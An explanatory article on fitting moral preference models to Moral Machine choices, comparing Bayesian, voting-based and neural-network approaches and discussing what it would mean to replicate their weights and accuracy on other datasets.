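# Learning moral preferences from human choices, and whether the results repeat on other datasets

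## Moral choice data and the models learned from it

A moral preference model is a statistical model, fitted to people's choices in moral dilemmas, that predicts which option a person or group will choose. Many of the choices used to fit such models come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and the next dilemma appears.

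### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million. The site continued to collect decisions after that and eventually gathered over 100 million, according to Rahwan.me's *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*.

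A session has 13 dilemmas. In each, a group of one to five characters lives and another group dies. The site has 20 character types, including a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma is entirely random. The other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, human or pet, and more lives or fewer. The software also randomises whether one of the groups is inside the car, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group survives if the car does nothing. Awad and colleagues estimate that there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

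The question is always "What should the self-driving car do?", and the site offers two answers. Visitors can't ask the car to choose at random or to ignore age, and researchers disagree about how much this restriction shaped the results. The outcomes are also certain, so whoever is in the way dies. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project tractable.

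Visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves. Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, describe a survey that they modelled on personality quizzes and designed for sharing. Traffic surged most when the site reached the front page of Reddit, which happened twice, and also rose sharply when popular livestreamers played through the dilemmas for their fans. Most of those who filled in the optional questionnaire were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the census bureau's figures for sex, age, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects held, apart from the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting corrects only for measured characteristics, and the survey did not measure interest in moral quizzes.

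Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Countries fell into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern, which differed in how strong these preferences were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

The first of those findings is based on the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of sparing a character when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies in the scenarios. For age, the effect was 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. Researchers still use these effects as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, scores each language model by the distance between its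 nine effects and the nine human ones. Predicting the choice in a particular dilemma requires a model of individual choices, because these effects are averages over all the scenarios on the website.

### From a click to a weight

The first step is to describe each option as a list of features, which are properties the model can use, such as the number of people saved or their age. In the opening dilemma, swerving saves three elderly people, two male and one female, who are all crossing illegally. Staying on course saves three passengers, two male and one female, one of whom is a child. A feature map is the rule that turns characters into such counts. For example, an elderly woman adds one each to "people", "elderly" and "female". Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) reduced the site's characters to abstract features in this way in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision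 Making*.

Each feature then gets a weight, a number that stands for how much the feature counts in the choice. Multiply every feature by its weight, add up the products, and the sum is the option's utility:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features and the w's the weights. "Utility" means only this sum and carries no claim about happiness or welfare. The logistic function turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of choosing option A over option B:

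P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

When the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%, but the probability never reaches 0 or 100%. Since only the difference matters, anything the two options share has no effect on the probability. In the opening dilemma, both options save three people, two male and one female, so the model can't learn anything from the answer about the effect of number or gender. It can learn about the effects of age, lawbreaking, and being a passenger rather than a pedestrian, and about swerving itself if the model has a feature for that.

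Suppose each person saved counts 1 and a child counts an extra 0.5. Two adults then have a utility of 2.0 and one child has a utility of 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so the logistic function gives a 62% chance that the respondent saves the adults. With the same weights, one child against one adult is 1.5 against 1.0, which is also a difference of 0.5, so the chance that the respondent saves the child is 62%.

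Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The original method gives each item its own score, whereas here the score is a sum over features, so the model can predict choices between groups that nobody has compared. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) traces the same rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden. McFadden proved that the rule follows if individual valuations vary around a common utility in a particular way. Because the formula is the same either way, the 62% could mean that 62 people in 100 would save the adults, or that one wavering person would save them 62 times in 100.

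The weighted sum is a strong assumption. With the weights above, three children score 4.5 and three adults score 3.0, and the difference of 1.5 gives an 82% probability of choosing the children, because the bonus for youth is added for each child. People may not reason like that. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, study choices about which patient should get a kidney and point to people who treat the number of a patient's dependents as either "none" or "any". A linear model can't represent that threshold. It will fit a compromise slope that depends on how many patients in the survey had one dependent and how many had four.

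Researchers build such models for more than description. Cousins and colleagues want AI systems that make decisions about patients in a way the people affected would recognise as their own. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to simulate elections on Moral Machine data, in which a voter's utility for a candidate is the weighted sum of the candidate's features. Uses like these assume that the weights describe the people themselves and would still hold if the questionnaire changed.

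### Fitting, priors and held-out accuracy

Nobody observes the weights directly, so researchers have a computer search for the weights that make a set of recorded choices, the training data, most probable. The choices must cover more than one kind of dilemma to determine the weights. In the example, let a person have weight *a* and a child have extra weight *b*. Two adults then weigh 2*a* and one child weighs *a* + *b*, a difference of *a* − *b*. If 62% of respondents save the adults, *a* − *b* is about 0.5, which fits *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 but fits *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 just as well. In a second dilemma, one child against one adult, the difference is *b*. If 62% save the child, *b* is about 0.5, so *a* must be about 1.

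Fitting the weights works well with millions of answers and a handful of weights, but not with one person's 13 answers and a couple of dozen weights. If a respondent saved the child every time there was one to save, increasing the child's weight would always make those answers more probable, so the search would never settle on a value. The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that the researcher assumes for the model's parameters before seeing the data. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable and so keeps the estimate moderate. Kim and colleagues instead centre each respondent's weights on a group norm, the average weights of that person's group, so that other members' answers help estimate the weights that 13 answers leave uncertain.

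A prior can strongly affect the result when there are few answers, though its influence shrinks as answers accumulate. Two teams with the same data but different priors may therefore report different moral weights. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their prior mainly for practicality.

Researchers check a fitted model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of choices it predicts correctly among answers from the same dataset that were set aside before fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the respondent chose the option to which the model gave a probability above 50%. Agrawal and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions and tested them on the remaining 20%. A model with weights for each character and two moral principles predicted 76.3% of the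 test decisions correctly. Kim and colleagues used each respondent's first eight answers for fitting and the last five for testing.

The procedure detects a model that has memorised its training data, which is a real risk when a model has many parameters. It is an imprecise check on the weights, because different weights can produce the same predictions. In the dilemma of two adults and one child, the model predicts that the respondent saves the adults whether the extra weight for the child is 0.1 or 0.9, so both weights receive the same score.

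Held-out accuracy can also rise because a model has learned peculiarities of how the data were collected, and adding more held-out data doesn't fix this. The held-out answers come from the same visitors as the training data, and the same software generated the dilemmas and asked the same question with the same two buttons. Any peculiarities of that setup are therefore present in both sets.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) cites a medical example in its discussion of moral choice models. Zech and colleagues found that models trained to diagnose patients from medical images had learned information specific to the hospital that supplied the images. Something similar has happened with human choices. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examines choices13k, a large online collection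 of choices between gambles that earlier researchers had used to train neural networks. In some questions, one gamble is plainly better than the other, yet participants' answers were closer to an even split than they should have been. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to noisier decisions in that dataset. A network that learned this pattern would predict other answers in choices13k well, but could mislead anyone who treated it as a theory of how people choose.

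Social scientists call this problem external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) follows Shadish, Cook and Campbell in defining it as how far a causal relationship holds across persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The obvious concern with moral choice data is that the respondents may differ from other people. If young men who follow livestreamers care less about the elderly than older people do, fitting and testing a model only on those young men will not reveal the difference. The scenarios are also a concern, because no group on the Moral Machine has more than five members. A weight of 1 per person describes choices in that range, and applying it to twenty lives against one is extrapolation. Answers may also depend on the wording, the medium, the time allowed and the permitted responses. Sivill wonders whether people who play a game take it seriously, and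 what they do when they get bored halfway through. Careless clicking would affect both the training answers and the held-out answers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their model only on data from the source they had used to infer its weights, and suggested trying it on other kinds of dilemmas. Sivill applied a version of it to choices from a German driving simulator to question whether the results were repeatable. Do researchers find the same weights and accuracy when they collect new moral choices from different people, with different scenarios and a different way of asking, and if not, which of those changes is responsible?

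## Fitting a moral preference model to one dataset

Researchers have fitted moral preference models to Moral Machine answers in several ways. Some teams produced weights that others could estimate again on new data. Other teams produced a rule for group decisions, or a neural network with no readable weights. The kind of result and how the team checked it determine what researchers can test with a second dataset.

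### Individual weights around a group norm

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome with 24 numbers. Twenty count the survivors of each character type, and the other four describe the situation. The situation numbers can also count people. If three pedestrians are crossing on a red light, the red-light number is 3, so the penalty for lawbreaking is three times as large as for one pedestrian.

Their feature map is a table of zeros and ones with 18 rows, one for each feature, and 24 columns, one for each character or circumstance. A 1 means that the character or circumstance has that feature. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020), which reused the scheme, lists the features: male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, crossing legally, crossing illegally, and intervention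 by the car.

Going from 24 weights to 18 simplifies the model slightly, but the larger benefit is that answers about elderly women now also help to estimate the weights for elderly men. This requires Kim and colleagues to assume that a feature adds the same amount whoever has it, so that a female doctor outranks a male doctor by as much as a woman outranks a man. Other fits to Moral Machine answers suggest that this is only roughly true. The supplement to *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* lists the weights of a model that treats each character separately. The woman's weight exceeds the man's by 0.17, but the gap is 0.25 between the large woman and the large man and only 0.04 between the female and the male doctor. That model also has terms for combinations of characters, which makes the comparison less clear.

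Kim and colleagues assume that each respondent's 18 weights are normally distributed around the group norm, and they estimate the norm, the individual weights and the spread together. They also estimate how the weights correlate. They argue that people who value infancy highly should also value pregnancy highly, because the two concepts are closely related.

The correlations matter most when a respondent has answered few questions. Suppose the group norm is 1.0 for infancy and 0.8 for pregnancy, both weights vary equally between people, and the correlation between them is 0.5. One respondent's answers give an estimate of 1.6 for infancy, but none of their questions included a pregnant woman. The best guess for that person's pregnancy weight is 0.8 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 1.0) = 1.1.

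The model also needs a prior for the 153 correlations between the eighteen weights. Kim and colleagues use the LKJ distribution (named after the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe), which assigns a probability density to every valid table of correlations. Its shape depends on a single number, η. At η = 1 all valid tables are equally probable, and higher values favour weaker correlations. Kim and colleagues set η to 2. With only two features, this would make a correlation of 0.9 about a fifth as probable as no correlation.

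With 18 features the prior is much stronger, because all the correlations have to be compatible with one another. Each correlation has about a 95% prior probability of being between −0.42 and 0.42, so a strong correlation in the fitted model means the data outweighed the prior. The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, so anyone who refits the model, as Sivill did with the German driving data, also needs a prior for how much people differ on each feature. Kim and colleagues do not specify one.

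They illustrated the method with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents, plotting the group norm, the correlations and three individual profiles. To measure accuracy, they picked 10,000 respondents at random from the whole website and drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. They treated each sample as a "group", although its members had only their visit to the site in common. With five test answers each, four respondents provide only 20, so one more correct prediction raises the accuracy by five percentage points.

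Kim and colleagues compare the full model with three simpler benchmarks to find out which of its parts help. The first two give everyone the same weights, one with a weight for each of the 24 original entries and the other with a weight for each of the 18 features. Comparing these two shows what the feature map contributes, and comparing the second with the full model shows what individual differences contribute. The third benchmark fits each respondent separately, without using anyone else's answers, so comparing it with the full model shows what the other respondents' answers contribute.

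No benchmark isolates the effect of the correlations. All three simpler models leave them out, so part of the gain that Kim and colleagues credit to individual differences or to the group may come from the correlations instead.

The accuracy of the full model and of the models with shared weights rises steadily as the sample grows. Accuracy does not improve when each respondent is fitted separately, because other people's answers can't affect that respondent's weights. Kim and colleagues present these results as curves and give no table of percentages.

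The ordering of the models is therefore a better target for a second study than the exact accuracy, which would also depend on how hard the new dilemmas were. Another team could check whether a person's later answers become easier to predict as other people join the sample, and whether the full model still beats separate fits. It could also survey another hundred Danes and check whether the weights in the group norm have the same signs and the trade-offs between them are similar in size.

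A dataset with response times allows one more check on the model. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 answers from 1,727 American respondents, dropped those that took longer than two minutes, and measured how far the model's predicted probability was from 50%. Respondents answered faster when the prediction was further from 50%, as one would expect if the predictions separate easy dilemmas from hard ones. This is useful evidence because the model was fitted without response times.

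### One model per voter, then an average

Kim and colleagues leave open what a car should do when people disagree. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose using models of the voters to decide. They fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, using 18.25 million answers, and averaged the weights into a single model. The car would pick the option with the highest utility under that model. They average in advance because a car has only a split second in an emergency, which is too little time to run 1.3 million models.

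Their choice formula uses the normal curve instead of the logistic function. A utility difference of 1 therefore gives an 84% chance of choosing the better option, compared with 73% in the logistic version, so their weights are not in the same units as those of Kim and colleagues.

Much of the paper is a proof about voting rules. Once the weights are averaged into a single model of this type, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties under any rule that meets two mild conditions. Common rules meet both, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the decision to average the weights and hardly at all on the choice of rule.

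The individual models are weak because each has 23 features, while the average voter gave about 14 answers. The features are the 20 character counts, the total number of characters, legality, and whether the group is inside the car. Some set of 23 weights will usually reproduce all 14 answers, so without a prior the estimates can grow without limit. Voters whose estimates happen to be large then affect the average more than voters with small ones.

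A second difficulty in comparing weights is that the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts. Adding 1 to the total's weight and subtracting 1 from each character's weight leaves every prediction unchanged, so two teams could publish quite different weights for "man" even though their models make identical predictions. This shift does not change the differences between characters' weights, such as girl minus man.

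Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. In their simulations with 20 features and 20 voters, models picked the right group decision among five options 75% of the time when fitted to 30 answers per voter, and 88% of the time when fitted to 100. They suggest that a shared distribution like the one Kim and colleagues use would help, and they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging should cancel out random slips, but it can't remove an error that most visitors share, such as one caused by the wording of the question.

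Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 test dilemmas, simulated an election among the individual models for each one, and checked whether the averaged model picked the same winner. Their main result is that it did so 98.2% of the time with two options, falling to 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging is a good shortcut for the simulated election, but not that the individual models predict what their voters would choose. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for Moral Machine answers, which a second dataset with more answers per person could provide. In a related food-donation project in Pittsburgh, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons.

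Averaging has a further consequence for repeatability, which follows from an analysis by Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They consider a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1 in the space of features, and the dilemmas vary equally in every direction. Two sets of weights then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The average points somewhere between the two groups, and the minority gets its way in this share of the disputed cases:

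minority's share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

If a minority makes up 30% of the population and its preference vector is 60° from the majority's, the average vector is 17° from the majority's, so the minority prevails in 28% of disputes. That share falls to 26% at 90°, 21% at 120° and 13% at 150°. The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more.

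The minority does worse if people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate its weights so that the average matches its true preferences exactly. Whenever the two groups settle into a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, but people whose answers would be used to program real cars might do so. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean doesn't help the minority, because the majority then prevails even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random would give the minority its proportional share, but would leave the decision to chance.

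Suppose a second survey reaches the same two groups, still 90° apart, but the former minority makes up 60% of the new sample instead of 30%. By the same formula, that group now prevails in 63% of disputes rather than 26%, and the two averaged models disagree on 18% of all dilemmas, even though nobody has changed their mind. The real figure would differ because most Moral Machine dilemmas vary one contrast at a time rather than every direction equally. Still, a pooled decision depends partly on who answered. To test one fairly, a second team has to reweight its sample to match the first or compare the two datasets group by group.

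### A neural network as a guide to missing features

A model can also fail because its list of features is incomplete. Agrawal and colleagues look for missing features with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Such a network can learn that a character's weight depends on which other characters are present, which a single weighted sum can't represent. If the network predicts a dilemma much better than the simple model, the simple model is probably missing a feature.

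The same three researchers developed the method further in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their network has 42 inputs, three layers of 32 units and over 3,000 parameters. The simple model has 22 weights: one for each character, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally.

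Comparing the simple model directly with the observed answers can mislead, because the largest gaps are often due to faults in the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of 649 answers chose to let the car hit the humans. The researchers found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which between 11% and 26% of respondents made that choice. The network predicted 17% and the simple model 12%, so both were probably closer to the truth than the data were. With 649 answers, chance can't explain a gap this large. A recording fault or one person's repeated clicking seems likelier, and either would be specific to this dataset.

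Comparing the simple model with the network revealed more plausible errors. In one dilemma, a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally, and the car had to swerve to save the human. The simple model predicted that 70% of respondents would let the human die. The network predicted 27%, and the actual share was 30%. The simple model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for lawbreaking, and together they outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. The researchers therefore added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals. They later added the Moral Machine's other built-in contrasts, then finer ones such as doctors against other people, and finally combinations of these with swerving and legality.

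| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| A weight for each character only | 71.9% |
| Both of the above (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Plus the site's six built-in contrasts | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations with swerving and legality | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

These tests are stricter than usual because the researchers split the data by dilemma rather than by answer, so the test dilemmas were new to every model. For comparison, they also predicted the majority answer to each dilemma, which was right 80.4% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the majorities were calculated from the same answers they were used to predict, so a dilemma with only one answer was always predicted correctly.

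The network needs a lot of data to be a useful guide. In both papers, the researchers plot accuracy against the number of decisions. The simple models do well with only as much data as a large laboratory study provides, and barely improve with more. The network starts out worse, and in the earlier paper it overtakes them only with more than 100,000 decisions. When the researchers added the six contrasts to its inputs, it improved on small datasets but not on large ones, which suggests that with enough data it had already learned them.

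The improvement from 75.6% to 76.8% is small. The corresponding models scored 76.3% and 77.4% in the earlier paper, so the accuracies shifted by 0.6 or 0.7 points between two analyses by the same people, about half of the improvement. A second team using another dataset should look for the same specific errors rather than the same gain in accuracy, and check whether a model without the human-versus-animal feature again wrongly predicts that people would sacrifice humans who cross illegally.

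Even that feature may partly reflect the Moral Machine's design. The researchers first added features for the six contrasts behind most of the site's dilemmas, and they conclude that respondents were sensitive to those contrasts. But the features may also work well because they identify which type of dilemma the software generated. Dilemmas from a different generator would help separate these explanations.

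Adding features also changes the meaning of the existing weights. In the final model, which has about 200 weights, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, although respondents did not value them equally. Much of the preference for humans is now captured by the human-versus-animal feature, which has a weight of 1.034. The weight of "man" can be meaningfully compared between two studies only if both models have the same features.

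The three researchers registered their predictions in advance and collected new data from 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. But the dilemmas came from the Moral Machine's own design tool and looked much like the original ones.

One experiment tested whether people are less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative is a dog. They were less willing in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. In the original data the difference was 22 to 35 points, and it was larger in every comparison. Some of the shrinkage comes from measuring the difference in percentage points. For example, when the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, the original respondents saved the criminal 50% of the time and the homeless person 79% of the time, while the new participants saved them 65% and 88% of the time. The gap fell from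 29 to 23 points, but in the logistic model the utility difference was about 1.3 in the old data and 1.4 in the new. In other comparisons the utility difference shrank too.

The result of another experiment, on children who cross illegally, is harder to interpret. When the car was heading for a boy, Moral Machine respondents saved him over an elderly man 64% of the time, but only 52% when each side also included an adult. For the new participants, the supplement lists 64% without the adults and 71% with them. If the column headings are right, the effect reversed. But the main text describes it as confirmed, so the headings may be swapped. The researchers' significance test can't resolve this, because it tests only whether the two percentages differ, not which is larger.

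The final experiment was about pedestrians who cross where there is no signal, and all eight of its predictions held. These experiments tested particular effects that the modelling had suggested. The researchers did not report how accurately the fitted model predicted the new participants' choices, which would have tested the model more directly.

### Networks without readable weights

Wiedeman and colleagues instead use a network to study what happens when people's weights don't follow the bell curve that Kim and colleagues assume. They simulated respondents with known weights, basing the averages and correlations loosely on the Danish results. The weights followed a bell curve in one simulated population and were skewed to different degrees in five others, with the same averages and correlations in all six. Each population had 3,000 members who answered 13 dilemmas, and 1,000 of those members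 served as the test set.

The network is a sequence of densely connected layers that maps the description of a dilemma directly to a predicted choice. Wiedeman and colleagues trained it on between 25 and 2,000 simulated people. They gave the competing Bayesian model the true group norm and correlations, which no real study would know, but it assumed that the population followed a bell curve. When the population was skewed, the network predicted better than the Bayesian model, even though it used no information about the individual it was predicting. Further training on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference. Even with a somewhat wrong prior, the Bayesian model always predicted better than separate fits to each person, which used no prior.

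Wiedeman and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts. All the respondents used for training and testing were simulated, so there is no finding about people to repeat. Human data could test the premise that real people's weights are not roughly bell-shaped. If they are, the network's advantage may disappear.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) train a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on human answers. It has two layers and about 104,000 parameters. Each input combines a character type, the number of such characters and the side they are on. Because the network sometimes gives inconsistent answers when the two sides swap places, they run it in both orders and average the results.

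Goel and colleagues used 5.4 million Moral Machine answers from people who had completed the site's survey, and set aside 1.7 million unique scenarios for validation. The model predicted 77.1% of these correctly, and a larger version reached 77.5%. These scores are close to those of the much simpler choice models above, although the answers came from a different subset of the data. They did not test the model on data from outside the Moral Machine.

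Because the network's weights were not readable, they generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas to find out what it had learned. They estimated how much each character's presence changed the prediction, holding group sizes constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability of saving a group by 12 percentage points and a criminal lowered it by 10. An elderly woman lowered it by 6 points and a cat by only 5, which is surprising given the strong preference for humans over animals in the original data. The artificial dilemmas may not resemble the site's, which could explain this result. Another team could train the same network on new answers and compare the ranking of characters, but it should use the same artificial dilemmas.

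Goel and colleagues also trace some preferences to specific parts of the network. For example, judgments about criminals depend mainly on the first layer, and the distinction between humans and animals depends mainly on the second. They identified 45 of the 256 units in one part of the second layer as encoding the moral ranking. Disabling these units reduced the network's agreement with a score based on its own character weights from 92.1% to 90.8%, a real but small effect. These findings describe the network rather than the respondents. It would make sense to retrain the original network from a different random starting point and check whether the same structure reappears before looking for it in a network trained on other people's choices.

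### How the assumptions differ

The most important difference between these approaches is how they handle disagreement. If half the people in a sample always saved the younger person and half always saved the older one, the model of Kim and colleagues would estimate a norm near zero for age, with a wide spread around it. That bell curve would describe the group poorly, because it peaks where there is nobody, but the eight answers used for fitting would usually be enough to tell which camp a person belongs to. The method of Noothigattu and colleagues would also fit two kinds of voter, but averaging them would remove age from the decision. The choice models and networks that give everyone the same prediction would put the probability at 50% and be right half the time, just as they would if everyone were indifferent to age.

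In a second sample with a 70–30 split, the averaged weights would now favour the larger camp, and the accuracy of a shared model would rise to 70%. Both changes would look like a failure to repeat the original result, even though individual weights would show the same two camps as before.

The approaches also make different assumptions about the features. A weighted sum assumes that every additional person counts the same, and the feature map makes the same assumption about being female or old. The networks need neither assumption, but they require far more data, which limits what a second team can do with them. Kim and colleagues designed their model for samples as small as a few dozen people, so a laboratory study with a hundred participants can estimate it afresh and compare the weights. The 1,300 answers from such a study would be too few to usefully retrain a network that needs over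 100,000 decisions. The team could only test how well the existing network predicts the new participants' choices.

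## Deciding what would count as repeating the result

Sivill set out to question the "repeatability" of Kim and colleagues' results and concluded that the work had "replicated" them. Both words have technical definitions, which vary between scientific bodies. Neither word specifies how much of the original result must appear again.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* bases its definitions of repeating a result on who does the work and whose artifacts they use. An artifact is any digital object from the study, such as software, a script or a dataset.

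Until 2020, ACM used "replicability" for repeating a result with the original authors' artifacts and "reproducibility" for repeating it without them. Many other sciences did the opposite. According to *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped the two definitions on the advice of a standards organisation. Older computing papers may therefore use the two words the other way round.

The other widely used definitions come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that the US Congress had requested.

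| Term | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team gets the same result again with the same setup | A term from the science of measurement: how close repeated measurements are when the operator, equipment and conditions stay the same |
| Reproducibility | A different team gets the same result with the authors' artifacts | Consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis |
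| Replicability | A different team gets the same result with artifacts it developed independently | Consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data |
| Generalizability | – | Results also apply in other contexts or populations |

"Repeatability across datasets" means whether researchers find a result again on independently collected data. Despite its name, it is a form of replicability under both the National Academies' and ACM's definitions. If the new respondents belong to a different population, the National Academies' term "generalizability" also applies. ACM's definitions don't clearly cover a team that runs the authors' code on new answers, because the code is the authors' artifact but the dataset isn't.

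Running the original code on the same data from 99 Danes would test only reproducibility. That is worth doing, but as the National Academies point out, an undetected error in the code would produce the same wrong answer again.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The National Academies advise researchers to specify which attribute of the earlier result they care about, such as its direction, its size or whether it passes some threshold. This choice can greatly change how many results count as repeated. When a large collaboration repeated selected results from 100 psychology studies, 36% of the new studies produced statistically significant results. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, compared each original effect with a 95% interval for the new one, and counted 77% as replicated.

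For a moral preference model, "the result" could be any of these claims:

1. Researchers can fit the same kind of model to the new answers, and it predicts held-out choices better than chance, which is 50% with two options.
2. The refitted model also beats the rival models that the original one beat.
3. The refitted weights have the same signs as the original weights and come in the same order.
4. The trade-offs between features are equal, within the error of the estimates. A trade-off is the ratio of two weights, such as the extra weight for a child divided by the weight for a person.
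5. The original weights predict the new choices without refitting, about as well as weights fitted to those choices.

The first four claims depend on refitting, which means estimating the same kind of model from scratch on the new dataset. The last claim is about transfer, which means using weights from one dataset to predict choices in another without re-estimating them.

In an invented example, a model fitted to one survey gives weights of 1.0 for each person saved, an extra 0.8 for a child and −0.6 for someone crossing illegally. The same kind of model fitted to a second survey gives 2.0, 0.6 and −0.4. The signs and order of the weights match, but the trade-offs differ. From the first survey to the second, the bonus for a child falls from 0.8 of a person to 0.3, and the penalty for crossing illegally falls from 0.6 of a person to 0.2.

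Suppose the second survey has five equally common dilemmas, and its respondents choose exactly as the refitted model predicts. The rival model compares only the number of lives and picks at random when the numbers are equal. The table gives the share of choices each model predicts correctly.

| Dilemma in the second survey | Refitted weights | Counting lives | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
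| Three adults or two children | 69% | 69% | 31% |
| One child or one adult | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Two adults crossing illegally or one crossing legally | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| One adult crossing legally or one crossing illegally | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Two adults or one | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Average | 72% | 67% | 53% |

The refitted model beats chance and the rival, so a team could truthfully report that the model works on new data. But the original weights predict these respondents' choices barely better than a coin toss, and much worse than counting lives. Two children outweigh three adults by 3.6 to 3.0 under the original weights, while the adults outweigh the children by 6.0 to 5.2 under the new ones.

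Beating chance is easy because most people would rather save more lives, and any model with a feature for the number of lives can learn that. Matching signs are only slightly stronger evidence. Few researchers would expect respondents to penalise children or reward lawbreaking, so most could have guessed all three signs without the first survey. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) remark in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* that scientists are seldom content with a model that gets the order right but the sizes badly wrong.

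Sivill's main evidence of replication is that a refitted model beat two benchmarks, one of which Kim and colleagues had not used. This supports the claim that the same kind of model works on new data, and part of the claim that it outperforms rival models. It does not show that weights fitted to the Danish or worldwide data would have predicted what German drivers did.

### Equal predictions from different weights

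Different weights can also earn equal scores on a second dataset. If the example leaves out the dilemma with two children and the one with two lawbreakers, the original and refitted weights favour the same side in every remaining dilemma. Both then predict 71% of choices correctly, even though their trade-offs differ as much as before. Busemeyer and Wang therefore tell researchers to check, before comparing models, that the models' predictions under the new conditions are distinguishable.

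A missing feature can have a similar effect. Suppose the children in one survey usually cross legally and the adults often don't, and the model has no feature for legality. The weight for a child will then include some of the respondents' dislike of lawbreaking, and held-out accuracy won't reveal this. In a second survey where children and adults break the law equally often, the weight for a child will be smaller even if nobody values children less. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* shows more generally that leaving a variable out of a choice model can change the weights of other variables correlated with it, whereas including an unnecessary variable doesn't distort the weights in large samples.

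Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. In Busemeyer and Wang's example, a straight line relating recall to elapsed time contradicts what psychologists know about forgetting, yet it may fit a small, noisy sample about as well as a sound theory does. A weighted sum of moral features could do well for the same reason.

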